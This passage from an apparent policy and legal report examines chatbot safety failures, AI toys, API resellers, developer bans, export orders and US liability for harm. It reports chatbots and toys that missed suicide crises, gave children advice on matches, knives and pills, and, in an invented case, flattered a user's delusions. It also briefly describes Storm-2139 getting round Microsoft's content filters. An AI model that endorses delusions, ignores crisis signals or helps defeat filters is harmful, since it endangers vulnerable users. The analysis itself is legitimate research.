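Tests of finished products suggest that many do badly, but the tests don't hold the model constant. Scienceline (2026) reported on a 2025 study that sent suicidal messages to 29 chatbots, 24 for mental health and five general-purpose models. According to the review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, 48.28%, or 14 of the 29, failed entirely to direct the user to emergency services. Model developers' own products can fail too. *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts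 in high-risk cases* (Becker's Behavioral Health) describes a February 2026 study in which OpenAI's health product triggered crisis alerts inconsistently, even when users described specific plans for self-harm.

Some children's toys are also third-party products built on general models. In 2025, the consumer group PIRG found that Kumma, a teddy bear that ran on an OpenAI model, told researchers how to find and light matches and talked in depth about sex (OPB, *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI*, 2025). In a later PIRG test described by Futurism, a toy rabbit whose maker said it used GPT-4o mini defined "kink" when researchers asked and raised new sexual subjects unprompted. Common Sense Media's *AI Toys* (2026) examined three other toys with test accounts for ages 6 to 13 and rated the risk unacceptable.

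RJ Cross, a researcher at PIRG, said in Consumers' Checkbook's *Unsafe Toys* that some companies had clearly made their toys more suitable for children than ChatGPT, but that the toys' guardrails varied in effectiveness and sometimes broke down entirely. PIRG's findings show that a maker can restrict a model for young children and still miss obvious problems. They don't show how common such failures are, because PIRG chose products it had reason to worry about.

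### Who should moderate?

The best argument for leaving moderation to applications is that they have more context about the conversation. A hospital pharmacist may need a direct answer about a fatal dose, while a lonely teenager who asks Max the same question needs a different response. OpenAI similarly says that developers are best placed to understand the risks of their own products. The review of suicide-prevention chatbots also supports this argument, concluding that designing for a clinical purpose matters more than the underlying AI.

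Privacy is another good reason to let intermediaries moderate. A hospital that can monitor its patients' conversations itself shouldn't have to give them to a developer. Specialist use is a weaker reason, because developers can make exceptions. OpenAI already reviews applications for less restricted access in the life sciences and cybersecurity, so it can serve a legitimate researcher without giving every wrapper the same access.

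Many application makers have little money for safety and earn more when users stay longer. Model companies also do little to find out who is building what. Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* reports that when PIRG tried to sign up as a developer with five companies, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked no substantive questions, and only Anthropic asked whether the product was for minors. PIRG then built a simulated teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each. PIRG's R.J. Cross accused the companies of "leaving child safety up to unvetted third parties and walking away".

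OpenAI answers that its rules on minors bind every developer and that it enforces them. This only partly answers the criticism, because enforcement usually begins after a product has reached children, and a question on the sign-up form would take almost no effort to add.

Applications need to be able to adjust moderation, but they should still be able to start with ChatGPT's protections. OpenAI could make a crisis response the default for API products that chat with the public, and let a hospital turn it off after explaining why. OpenAI would have to disclose any text it added to the model's input, because businesses and researchers rely on knowing what the model receives. It could also require safety identifiers for the same products. A wrapper with 10,000 users already has an account number for each, so adding the identifiers would take only a small change to its software.

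## Enforcement by developers, courts and governments

Most developers ask customers for little information at sign-up, so they mostly deal with bad customers after giving them access. Enforcement therefore mainly means revoking that access, which a company can do to its own customers without a court order.

### Account bans and identity checks

An account ban is the quickest sanction because the developer decides when to impose it. The customer immediately loses access to every model on the account. This is severe for an honest wrapper, but a relay may only need to buy another account.

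Trying to shut down the relays' servers has similar limits. The relays that Team Cymru first confirmed were on 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them, according to Markovic. Even if the largest host removed all its relays, about nine in ten would still be running. Team Cymru gave the relays' addresses to the affected developers, who can now watch for traffic from them.

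Identity checks are meant to make it harder for banned users to open replacement accounts. Since 2025 OpenAI has asked organisations to verify an official identity document before they can use some of its more advanced API models. This should discourage someone who would otherwise return with a new email address, but it may be less of a deterrent to organised sellers, who have more money and more to gain.

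A case about software certificates suggests that revoking credentials may not stop such sellers. The legal blog internetcases summarises a May 2026 ruling against people who used shell companies and forged identity documents to obtain certificates for verifying a program's origin. They carried on after Microsoft revoked more than 200 certificates in October 2025, and the court took this as a reason to step in. The case didn't involve AI models, but relay operators also depend on credentials they can replace.

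### Ownership rules and subscription limits

In September 2025, Anthropic added an ownership test to its terms, which already excluded certain regions, including China. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explained that companies from those regions had kept using Claude through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. The new rule excludes any organisation whose ownership subjects it to control from an unsupported region, wherever it operates. That includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there.

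The ownership percentage is hard to apply when stakes are indirect or divided among several companies. If a Beijing company owns 60% of a Dublin holding company that owns 60% of a Berlin software firm, multiplying the stakes gives the Beijing company only 36% of the Berlin firm, but it can outvote the other shareholders at both levels. Anthropic would presumably exclude the Berlin firm, because the rule also covers control. If six unrelated Chinese companies each own 9% of another firm, their combined 54% seems to exclude it, even though none of the six controls it.

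Anthropic justified the rule by citing laws that can compel such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and it also mentioned distillation. The rule gives Anthropic a clear ground for closing a subsidiary's account, but it did not stop determined customers. The distillation campaign Anthropic attributes to Alibaba ran from May to July 2026, well after the rule took effect.

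The Atlantic Council describes how QuaDream, an Israeli spyware company restricted by export controls, reached European customers through a subsidiary outside Israel. A list of banned companies can similarly become outdated whenever those companies reorganise. A test of ownership works better, provided the developer can find out who the owners are.

In 2026 Anthropic also limited the use of consumer subscriptions in third-party tools. A coding tool that runs on its customers' flat-rate subscriptions gives them access to Claude very cheaply. The limit removes that low price, though the tool's users can still get Claude by paying by the token. It may also make relays that split subscriptions easier to spot, because less legitimate traffic will look like theirs. The limit also affects hobbyists who have no connection to a relay.

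### OpenAI's suspension of FoloToy

OpenAI's suspension of FoloToy, the Singapore company that makes the Kumma teddy bear, is the best-known case of a developer cutting off a company because of how its product behaved. OpenAI suspended FoloToy in mid-November 2025, after PIRG published its findings about the bear. A spokesperson told NPR (2025) that the suspension was for violating OpenAI's policies on minors. FoloToy stopped selling its AI toys and announced a safety audit.

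FoloToy put its toys back on sale later that month, after what it called a full week of review. Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* reported that GPT-5.1 was among the models customers could choose on FoloToy's website. The headline overstated the evidence, because neither company had confirmed that OpenAI had restored access. AFP, however, found a statement on FoloToy's site that the bear now used Coze, a chatbot platform owned by ByteDance.

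When PIRG returned to the subject in 2026, FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1. OpenAI said the company's access was still revoked but would not clarify further. PIRG said FoloToy might be lying about the model. Landymore suggested that it might have opened an account under another name or be running one of OpenAI's open-weight models. FoloToy could also have been buying access through a cloud platform or a router, since a ban from OpenAI's API doesn't automatically close accounts elsewhere.

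The suspension had some effect. FoloToy lost at least its official access and about a week of sales before the holidays, and it stopped using GPT-4o, the default model in PIRG's worst conversations with the bear about sex. PIRG also said that the company had changed the toy after its audit (The National, 2025). But some of the dangerous answers, including where to find knives and pills, came when PIRG had set the bear to use a model from Mistral. OpenAI could not prevent those answers or recall the toy.

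The example may not have deterred other makers. PIRG found at least five toys advertised online as using Gemini, even though Google bans such products. Some of these claims may be false, but Google could check them more easily than a parent could because it has customer records.

### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in the federal court for the Eastern District of Virginia over resold access to AI services. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), members of the network, which the company calls Storm-2139, used exposed customer credentials to get into AI services, altered what those services would do and resold the access. Some buyers used it to make sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

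Judge Michael Nachmanoff let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). The court granted a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which both stop conduct before trial. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) sets out seven claims, two of them under the same copyright law. A developer that sued a relay would probably start with the same claims. The last column below is an inference from the complaint, and the court has not ruled on it.

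| Law | What Microsoft alleged | Would it fit a relay with no stolen credentials? |
|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Defendants entered Microsoft's computers without authorisation and caused a loss of at least $5,000 in a year | Less well, because the account holder had permission to enter |
| Digital Millennium Copyright Act | They got around the API keys and content filters that control access to Microsoft's copyrighted software, and supplied others with tools to do so | Doubtful if the relay uses a valid key in the ordinary way |
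| Lanham Act, on trademarks and false origin | Their images carried hidden data naming Microsoft as the source | Perhaps, if the relay sells another model under the developer's name |
| Racketeering law | They ran a joint enterprise through wire fraud and the misuse of access credentials | Only if the relay also commits fraud, for example with stolen cards |
| Virginia law on trespass and interference | They burdened Microsoft's computers and drained its customers' accounts | Possibly, if the relay persuades account holders to break their contracts |

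The computer-fraud claim depends heavily on the theft of the keys. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person doesn't break the federal computer-fraud law merely by using permitted access for a forbidden purpose. A relay operator who shares out a subscription he bought himself could rely on that decision, but someone using keys taken from another company could not.

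The named defendants all appeared to live abroad, which was a further difficulty. Microsoft argued that they had used a server in Virginia and internet addresses ending in .org and .net, whose registries are in Reston, in the same state. If courts accept that reasoning, an American developer can reach parts of a foreign relay's equipment even when it can't reach the operator. Some of the relays that Team Cymru examined also ran on rented servers in the United States.

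Microsoft also asked for damages. It alleged at least 2,500 deliberate acts of circumvention, for which the copyright law allows $200 to $2,500 each, or $500,000 to $6.25 million in total. It asked for the same rate on another 2,500 acts of supplying the tools. Damages would be hard to collect from a defendant in Iran.

The case clearly disrupted the group. After the court unsealed the filings in January 2025, people in its chat channels speculated about who the defendants were, and suspected members wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. Some also published the lawyers' personal details. Microsoft took the reaction as evidence of a strong deterrent effect, but panic among people who had just been sued doesn't show that others were deterred. Microsoft says it had already cancelled and replaced the stolen Azure keys around September 2024, which was a simpler step than suing.

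How the case ended is less clear. Microsoft had identified two people in Illinois and Florida but did not name them publicly because of possible criminal investigations. It said it was preparing criminal referrals. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a later history of its operations, describes the seizure of the group's domains but no arrest, conviction or award of damages. It also reports arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt from other operations, so Microsoft probably had no similar result to announce in this case, although investigations can stay secret for a long time.

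Microsoft used racketeering law again in June 2026, treating the users of two separate malware programs as one conspiracy because both programs relied on the same infrastructure. A developer could try the same approach against the account merchants, pool operators and relays that supply one another, if it could show that they knowingly took part in fraud.

### The export order of June 2026

The American government's most direct intervention came on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't tell its users' nationalities in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. The government lifted the order nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to extra safeguards, according to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026),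 an opinion article by Michael Aaron Cody.

Export controls restrict the movement of goods, services, technology and information across borders (Cremean, 2026). The Commerce Department relied partly on a section of the Export Control Reform Act that permits interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the two models made possible. The order also covered nearly everyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, as well as organisations incorporated abroad.

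The essay suggests that Anthropic had a plausible way to avoid the order, because the rules exempt software that is already widely available. The exemption doesn't clearly cover Anthropic, since its customers receive answers, not a copy of the software. But for the same reason, it is debatable whether selling those answers exports the software at all. Lawyers had little time to test either argument before the government withdrew the order.

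Egan (2026), in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, described the controls as "unprecedented". Rozenshtein, a law professor, called the letter "standardless" and said it relied on contested technical facts. Cody thinks the reversal showed how hard such a ban is to sustain while other companies offer comparable models. However, the government did get new safeguards, so the order may have worked as a way to pressure Anthropic.

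An order like this would be even harder to apply through a wrapper. Anthropic would have to trust the wrapper to check its users' nationalities, or cut off the wrapper entirely, including its American users.

### Powers the government could use against resellers

*Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Lawfare article by Tal Feldman and two colleagues, argues that the US government already has the tools to act against relays that serve China. Several powers are in force, but the government can't use all of them against every relay.

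Enforcement against a relay depends largely on whether a government or a company made the rule it breaks. Chainalysis writes that the American government bars people in China from using Claude and ChatGPT. Feldman and colleagues attribute the restriction to the companies, which matches Anthropic's description of its terms. Breaking a company's terms can lead to an account ban or a lawsuit, but isn't a crime in itself. A prosecutor would need another basis for charges, such as stolen payment cards, a customer on a restricted list or a government control on the particular model.

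| Power | Status | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on a named model | The power is in force; the June 2026 order has ended | A decision by the Commerce Department that the technology needs control |
| Entity List | In force | Commerce must name the organisation; suppliers then need a licence to send it controlled items |
| Economic sanctions | In force | The government must name the target, usually freezing its American assets and barring Americans from dealing with it |
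| Criminal law on fraud and computer misuse | In force | Proof of deception or unauthorised access, and a defendant or assets within reach |
| Customer identification by cloud companies | Proposed in January 2024 | A final rule, and a definition of cloud services that covers model APIs |

The Entity List and sanctions work best against a business with a stable name, a bank account and American suppliers. They could hurt a large laboratory that buys through relays, but a relay that operates from a rented office and can change its web address has much less to lose. Sanctions might still work against the market's payment channels, because the companies that issue the main stablecoins can freeze tokens.

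An earlier Lawfare article on China's open-source AI describes export listings, sanctions and prosecutions as tools for restricting inputs. These tools don't change the subsidies and other incentives that encourage Chinese companies to build and release models. By the same reasoning, closing relays would not reduce their customers' demand for Claude.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed rules that would require American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers, as banks already do. The proposal included duties for foreign resellers, but the department had not made the rules final when the administration changed a year later. The House Select Committee on the CCP reported that Chinese customers get around chip controls by renting computing power in the cloud, and blamed gaps in both policy and enforcement.

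Even a final version might miss most of the relay trade. The proposal was about computing services on which customers can run software they choose, and someone who buys answers from Claude through an API isn't doing that. The rules could apply to the rented servers that relays run on, and perhaps to models hosted on a cloud platform, but Congress or the Commerce Department would probably need broader wording to cover a developer's own API.

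Agencies can also issue warnings, which help developers and hosts decide what to look for but don't require a relay to close. In September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA jointly warned that Chinese AI firms were distilling American models on a large scale.

AI toys are also subject to a separate law on children's online privacy. In March 2026, Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) wrote to the Federal Trade Commission with concerns about AI toys under this law. The letter cited PIRG's finding that some toys had collected children's data without the required consent. The Commission could act against a toy maker on that ground whichever model the toy used, even if a bear switched from OpenAI to Mistral. However, the law concerns the data a toy collects, so a different rule would have to cover the bear's remarks about knives.

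### Why bans fit retired models poorly

OpenAI suspended FoloToy over what its Kumma bear told children, and Microsoft sued Storm-2139 over stolen credentials and abusive images. Neither case was about keeping an old model available. Kumma ran on GPT-4o after OpenAI first withdrew the model from ChatGPT, but OpenAI was still selling it to developers and did not object to the model's age in its statement about the suspension.

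A wrapper that offers GPT-4o today is buying a model that OpenAI still sells. It may need approval under the November rule if it gives customers direct access, and it must follow the same usage policy as everyone else. If it meets these requirements, OpenAI has no breach to punish. Banning it would also cut off its access to newer models, which OpenAI presumably wants it to adopt.

OpenAI can stop the sale more simply by shutting GPT-4o down, as it plans to do on 14 January, without investigating any customers. If it thought the model too risky for companion apps before then, it could set conditions for all customers using the model, such as a safety identifier for each user and an age check. That would be fairer than singling out one wrapper for a practice that OpenAI permits.

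Ordinary enforcement does fit two related cases. If an Azure customer lets third parties use its old deployment of a model that Microsoft has closed to new customers, Microsoft could suspend the account for unauthorised resale. A wrapper might also keep advertising GPT-4o after switching to another model. This would deceive its customers, who would have a stronger complaint than OpenAI, although OpenAI might object to the use of its product's name.

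### What stricter checks cost

Researchers are among the people most likely to suffer from tighter access. The CISPA audit traced papers to relays, which some researchers may have used because they couldn't get or pay for an official account. Closing relays would have spared them unreliable results, but might have left them with no access to the models they were studying. The June order went further and interrupted work on Fable and Mythos everywhere, including at American universities.

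Identity checks also put users' privacy at risk. Someone who talks to Max through their own OpenAI key may have told him things they have told nobody else, and a verified account links those conversations to their legal name. A thief who stole both could blackmail them. The developer can reduce this risk by having an outside company check the document and report only whether it passed, though that company then becomes a target for thieves.

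People in excluded regions often use a relay instead of an official account. In a comment published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, a reader argued that bans push demand into less visible channels rather than removing it, and that these channels have weaker accountability and a greater incentive to sell users' conversations. This is opinion, but it is consistent with what is known of the relay market. A stricter ban can therefore leave a developer knowing less about who uses its model.

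Anthropic replies that the risk comes from governments, not from the preferences of individual users. This is a reasonable answer for a subsidiary of a large company that its home government could compel to hand over data, but it is less convincing for a student in Beijing who wants help with a programming exercise. Anthropic could fairly add that it can't tell the student from the laboratory when both connect through the same relay, though the student uses the relay partly because of Anthropic's regional ban.

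Restrictions may also drive customers to other models. Another Lawfare article reports that Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2% of the tokens sent through OpenRouter in late 2024 to a majority in 2026, and argues that American attempts to deny access may have accelerated the change. Price probably explains much of the growth, since these models cost a fraction as much, and most of it can't be a reaction to an order that lasted less than three weeks. But the order gave foreign businesses a new reason to want a model that the US government can't switch off. A company that downloads one also avoids the developer's checks, the risk of an account ban, and any retirement date.

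## Liability for harm under United States law

Bans and export orders can stop a service but don't compensate people it has already harmed. In the United States, an injured user would normally have to sue under tort law, the mostly state-level rules on when one party must pay for another's injury. No American court appears to have decided a case about a model that reached the user through a wrapper after the developer had dropped it from its own app. The closest cases are the lawsuits over ChatGPT and Character.AI, a companion chatbot app.

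### A hypothetical case

The following facts are invented. Ruth, an adult in California, talked to her companion Max in ChatGPT throughout 2025. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the app in February 2026, she moved Max to a small companion service that called gpt-4o-2024-11-20 through OpenAI's API. The service's system prompt told Max to be loyal and supportive. The terms Ruth accepted warned of manipulation and dependency, much as just4o.chat's do.

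Over the next seven months she came to believe that her neighbours were poisoning her tomatoes. Max agreed and praised her for noticing. Twice she told him that she no longer wanted to live, and he answered warmly without mentioning a crisis line. She stopped seeing her doctor. In September 2026 she spent three weeks in hospital with psychosis, and she lost her job.

Ruth could sue the service and OpenAI. If the service had rented GPT-4o on Azure instead, she could also sue Microsoft.

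### What courts have decided so far

A complaint's allegations are one side's account. If the defendant asks for dismissal, the judge assumes the factual allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a legal claim. Many cases then settle, which normally leaves open whether the defendant did anything wrong.

| Litigation | Allegation | Rulings | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, California | ChatGPT's design contributed to suicides and mental illness | The cases proceed together; no reported decision on whether GPT-4o was defective | None reported for the group |
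| Soelberg estate's federal suit | ChatGPT fed the delusions of a man who killed his mother and himself | In April 2026 a judge let the suit run alongside a related state case | None reported |
| Suits by state attorneys general | OpenAI made unfounded claims that ChatGPT was safe | None reported | None reported |
| Garcia v. Character Technologies, Florida | A companion chatbot contributed to a 14-year-old's suicide | In May 2025 a judge let nearly all the claims proceed | January 2026, on undisclosed terms |

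The California group began with 12 lawsuits. Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate them in February 2026, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported that the group had grown to 33 cases before Judge Ethan Schulman by 1 December.

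Many of the lawsuits allege harm to adults. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises eight of the first cases from the plaintiffs' motion. Five concern deaths, and only two involve minors. In one of the eight cases, the family of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin alleges that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after OpenAI upgraded it to GPT-4o, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025).

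The suits closest to Ruth's are those of Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who survived. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents them, alleges that months of manipulation by ChatGPT left both with psychosis. But Hill and Works used OpenAI's own app, so their cases won't decide what duty OpenAI owes to users of another company's product.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and Florida had sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight states mainly accuse the company of promising safety while selling a harmful product. The states also treat sycophancy and imitated emotion as ways to build dependency. Ruth would make much the same complaint about Max, but she would have to connect it to her own injury.

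*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025) is more useful for a case about an intermediary, because Megan Garcia sued both Character Technologies and Google, which did not run the Character.AI app. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, spent months talking to the app's imitations of *Game of Thrones* characters before he died in 2024. Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida dismissed the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress but allowed the main claims against both companies to continue.

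The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or seek to reopen it. Duffy reported for CNN that the defendants had also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. No jury considered Google's role. The 2025 decision remains a trial judge's early interpretation of Florida law, which a California court could find persuasive but would not have to follow.

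### Negligence

Negligence means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. To prove it, Ruth would have to show that a defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her injury.

Companies have argued that they have no general duty to prevent people from harming themselves. Florida courts do impose such a duty on some grounds, including custody of the person, but Garcia conceded that the defendants never had custody of her son. Judge Conway found another ground because, on the facts alleged, the defendants had released a product that created a foreseeable risk and were in a position to control it.

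That reasoning fits the companion service well, because the service chose the model, wrote Max's instructions and stored the conversations in which Ruth said she didn't want to live. OpenAI's free moderation tool would probably have flagged those messages, and the service could have shown her a crisis line without changing the model.

OpenAI knew much less about Ruth. In a case about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it argued that it could not have known what a ChatGPT user planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This argument is stronger when the user reaches the model through a wrapper that sends no safety identifiers. Ruth could reply that OpenAI didn't need to know about her, because her complaint would be that it sold companion services a model it knew could reinforce delusions and didn't require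 them to add safeguards.

Ruth would still have trouble proving causation, since psychosis has many causes and her illness might have developed without Max. The service could also argue that her attachment began in ChatGPT. A jury that agreed would assign some of the blame to OpenAI, and Ruth might have a separate claim against OpenAI for the period when she was its direct customer.

### Defective design

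Under strict product liability, a seller can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. In California, a design can be defective under either of two tests: the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the defendant has to show that the benefits outweigh the risks.

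Ruth would argue that a companion that endorses delusions is defective, and that newer models offered a safer alternative. The service would answer that its customers came for GPT-4o's manner and had rejected those models. This is a serious argument about benefits, but the service could have kept the model's warmth and still checked messages for signs of a crisis.

Strict liability applies only to products, and OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. Courts disagree about whether software is a product. Judge Conway cited one California decision that treated Facebook as closer to a service, and another in which a federal judge allowed product claims over particular features of social media platforms. She ruled that Garcia could bring product claims over the Character.AI app's missing age checks and its characters' human mannerisms, but not over the ideas the characters expressed.

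That distinction is hard to apply to sycophancy. Max's agreement about the tomatoes is an idea expressed in words, but the tendency to agree comes from how OpenAI trained the model. Ruth would do better to challenge that tendency and the missing crisis response than any particular sentence.

An API also looks less like a product than an app does, because the customer pays for each piece of text that a remote computer produces. Even if a court called it a service for that reason, OpenAI could still be liable for negligence. Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame* describes a 2026 suit by the insurer Nippon Life that treats OpenAI as a service provider and alleges that ChatGPT practised law without a licence.

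### Failure to warn

A seller may also be liable for failing to warn about a danger it knew of or could have discovered. Ruth would have to show that a proper warning would have changed what she did. Judge Conway noted that under Florida law this claim fails if the plaintiff ignored the warning label or already knew of the risk.

The service did warn Ruth, so this would probably be her weakest claim against it. She could argue that the warning was too easy to miss because it was a line in the terms of service, or that users wouldn't understand from the word "dependency" that a chatbot may endorse a delusion.

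OpenAI never dealt with Ruth and could invoke a rule for suppliers who sell through other companies. California's Supreme Court held in *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016) that a supplier can meet its duty to warn by adequately warning an intermediary, or by selling to one that already understands the danger. In either case, the supplier must actually and reasonably rely on the intermediary to pass the warning on. A hospital software company might be such an intermediary. OpenAI would find it harder to show that it relied on a two-person companion service whose staff and safeguards it had never examined.

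### OpenAI and Microsoft as suppliers of a component

If the companion app is a product, GPT-4o is one of its components. Under the Florida rule in Garcia, a component's maker can be liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker substantially participated in building it into a product and this made the product defective.

Garcia alleged that Google contributed technology to Character.AI's model and supplied computing power the app could not exist without. Judge Conway held that this was enough for the suit against Google to proceed at an early stage, though merely making similar technology public would not have been. Google disagreed with the ruling, and Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes the company's statement that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it.

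OpenAI could not say that about GPT-4o, which it trained and which wrote every reply Ruth received. The first situation therefore fits OpenAI better than it fitted Google, but the second fits worse, because OpenAI sells API access to almost anyone and had no part in designing Ruth's companion app. Google's relationship with Character Technologies was much closer. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that Character AI's technology came out of Google, which later licensed it and hired key engineers.

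OpenAI's best defence is that the model was safe enough as a general component and that the service made it dangerous. The system prompt would be important evidence. A jury could blame the service for most of what followed if the prompt told Max never to contradict Ruth, but the defence would be weaker if the prompt was a mild request for friendliness. OpenAI's 2025 services agreement forbids customers to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", but leaving out a crisis feature that the API never had probably doesn't count as bypassing one.

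Microsoft's liability would depend on what it sold to the service. If the service had rented ordinary servers from Microsoft and called OpenAI's API from them, Microsoft would have supplied little more than computing infrastructure. But if the service had bought GPT-4o on Azure, Microsoft would have run the model, filtered the messages and charged for each token. It would then look more like a distributor of the component, and California can hold distributors strictly liable for products they didn't design.

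Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of another company's wrongdoing and substantial help with it. Judge Conway thought that internal research into the dangers of Google's models could support an inference that Google had this knowledge. She also distinguished Google's tailored cloud services from generic ones that anyone could use. Ruth would struggle to meet this test unless someone had told OpenAI or Microsoft about this particular service and that company had kept supplying it.

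### Does retirement show that OpenAI knew of a danger?

Ruth's lawyers would probably tell the jury that OpenAI removed GPT-4o from its own app but kept selling it to others for the same use. The retirement alone proves little about what OpenAI knew, though the argument sounds damning.

Developers also retire models because of cost or low use, and OpenAI cited low use for GPT-4o. It withdrew GPT-4.1 and o4-mini on the same day, and neither has a comparable reputation for encouraging delusions. The continued API sales of GPT-4o might show that OpenAI was indifferent to a known danger, or that it didn't think the model was dangerous.

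There is better evidence of knowledge. In April 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too sycophantic. Families began suing over GPT-4o later that year. OpenAI started moving sensitive ChatGPT conversations to other models, which suggests it thought some replies needed more care. Internal test results and emails could be even stronger evidence, and Ruth's lawyers could demand them before trial.

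One rule of evidence would affect Ruth's case differently from those of many people now suing OpenAI. Courts generally don't let plaintiffs use safety improvements a company made after an injury to prove negligence, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make them. Zane Shamblin died before OpenAI retired GPT-4o, so OpenAI could try to keep the retirement out of his family's case. Ruth became ill seven months after the retirement, so the rule wouldn't exclude it from her case. But the rule might exclude the October 2026 shutdown notice, which came after she went into hospital.

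Using this rule would be awkward for OpenAI, since it would have to describe a retirement as a precaution after publicly attributing it to low use. Federal courts apply the rule to claims of defective design as well as negligence, but California's Supreme Court has held that the state's version doesn't cover strict liability. A jury in a California state court might therefore hear evidence of a retirement that a federal court would exclude.

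### Accepted risks, minors and gross negligence

The service would first point to its terms, in which Ruth agreed to bear the risk of manipulation and dependency. California courts often enforce such waivers for optional activities such as gyms and motor racing, if the wording is clear. They are much less willing to enforce them for essential services such as medical care. A companion app is probably closer to a gym, unless the service advertises it as therapy.

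In California, even a valid waiver generally can't excuse gross negligence (an extreme departure from reasonable care), fraud or deliberate injury. It also doesn't defeat a consumer's strict liability claim for personal injury. If a service failed to notice Ruth's messages, the waiver might still protect it against an ordinary negligence claim, but the service would probably lose that protection if its staff had read both messages and done nothing.

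The clause could also help Ruth, because a company that lists manipulation and dependency in its terms can hardly claim they were unforeseeable. But even if a court refused to enforce the clause as a waiver, the service could still use it as evidence that it had warned her. OpenAI might get no protection from the clause unless the terms also covered the service's suppliers.

If Ruth were sixteen, the waiver would be much weaker. California lets minors cancel most contracts before they turn 18 or within a reasonable time afterwards. Parents can sometimes sign a valid release for a child, as they do for school sports, but a box a teenager ticked alone is poor evidence of a parent's consent.

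### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, so people usually can't sue a social network over another user's post. It still protects large companies in some cases over third-party products. In September 2026, a federal judge used it to dismiss, for now, claims that Google had falsely advertised its app store as safe when it contained scam apps, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*.

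Max's replies are different, because no other user wrote them. Section 230 does not protect anyone responsible even "in part" for creating the information. OpenAI trained the model that composed the replies, and the service wrote the instructions that shaped them. A router that passed the text along unchanged would have a better claim to protection than OpenAI or the service. Microsoft's claim would fall somewhere in between, since its computers generated the text using a model OpenAI had trained. No appeals court appears to have settled how Section 230 applies to generated text, so a defendant would probably still raise it as a defense.

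Companies may also argue that the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes. Judge Conway allowed Character Technologies to raise its users' right to receive speech, but said she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the model's output was speech. The defendants had compared the output to video games and social media without explaining why words produced by a model are expressive. Her decision left them free to argue the point again later.

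Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* reports that a California federal judge faced a similar question in August 2026 and held that algorithms that predict what users will find interesting are not protected speech. But a model that predicts text differs from a feed that ranks posts. A rule that generated text is never protected would also let a state ban chatbots from discussing politics, which seems hard to accept.

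A person wrote Max's system prompt, so the service could plausibly call his character a creative work. But claiming authorship of Max for free-speech purposes would make it harder for the service to argue under Section 230 that someone else had provided his words.

### Blaming the model, and California's AB 316

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The company therefore could not defend itself by saying that nobody there told Max to endorse a delusion and that the AI did it by itself.

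The law plainly covers OpenAI, which developed GPT-4o. The service used the model, whether or not adding a system prompt counts as modifying it. If the service had also fine-tuned GPT-4o, it would be a modifier on almost any reading. Microsoft's coverage is uncertain. Microsoft could argue that its customer used the model and that it only provided the machines, but Ruth could answer that running a model for money counts as using it.

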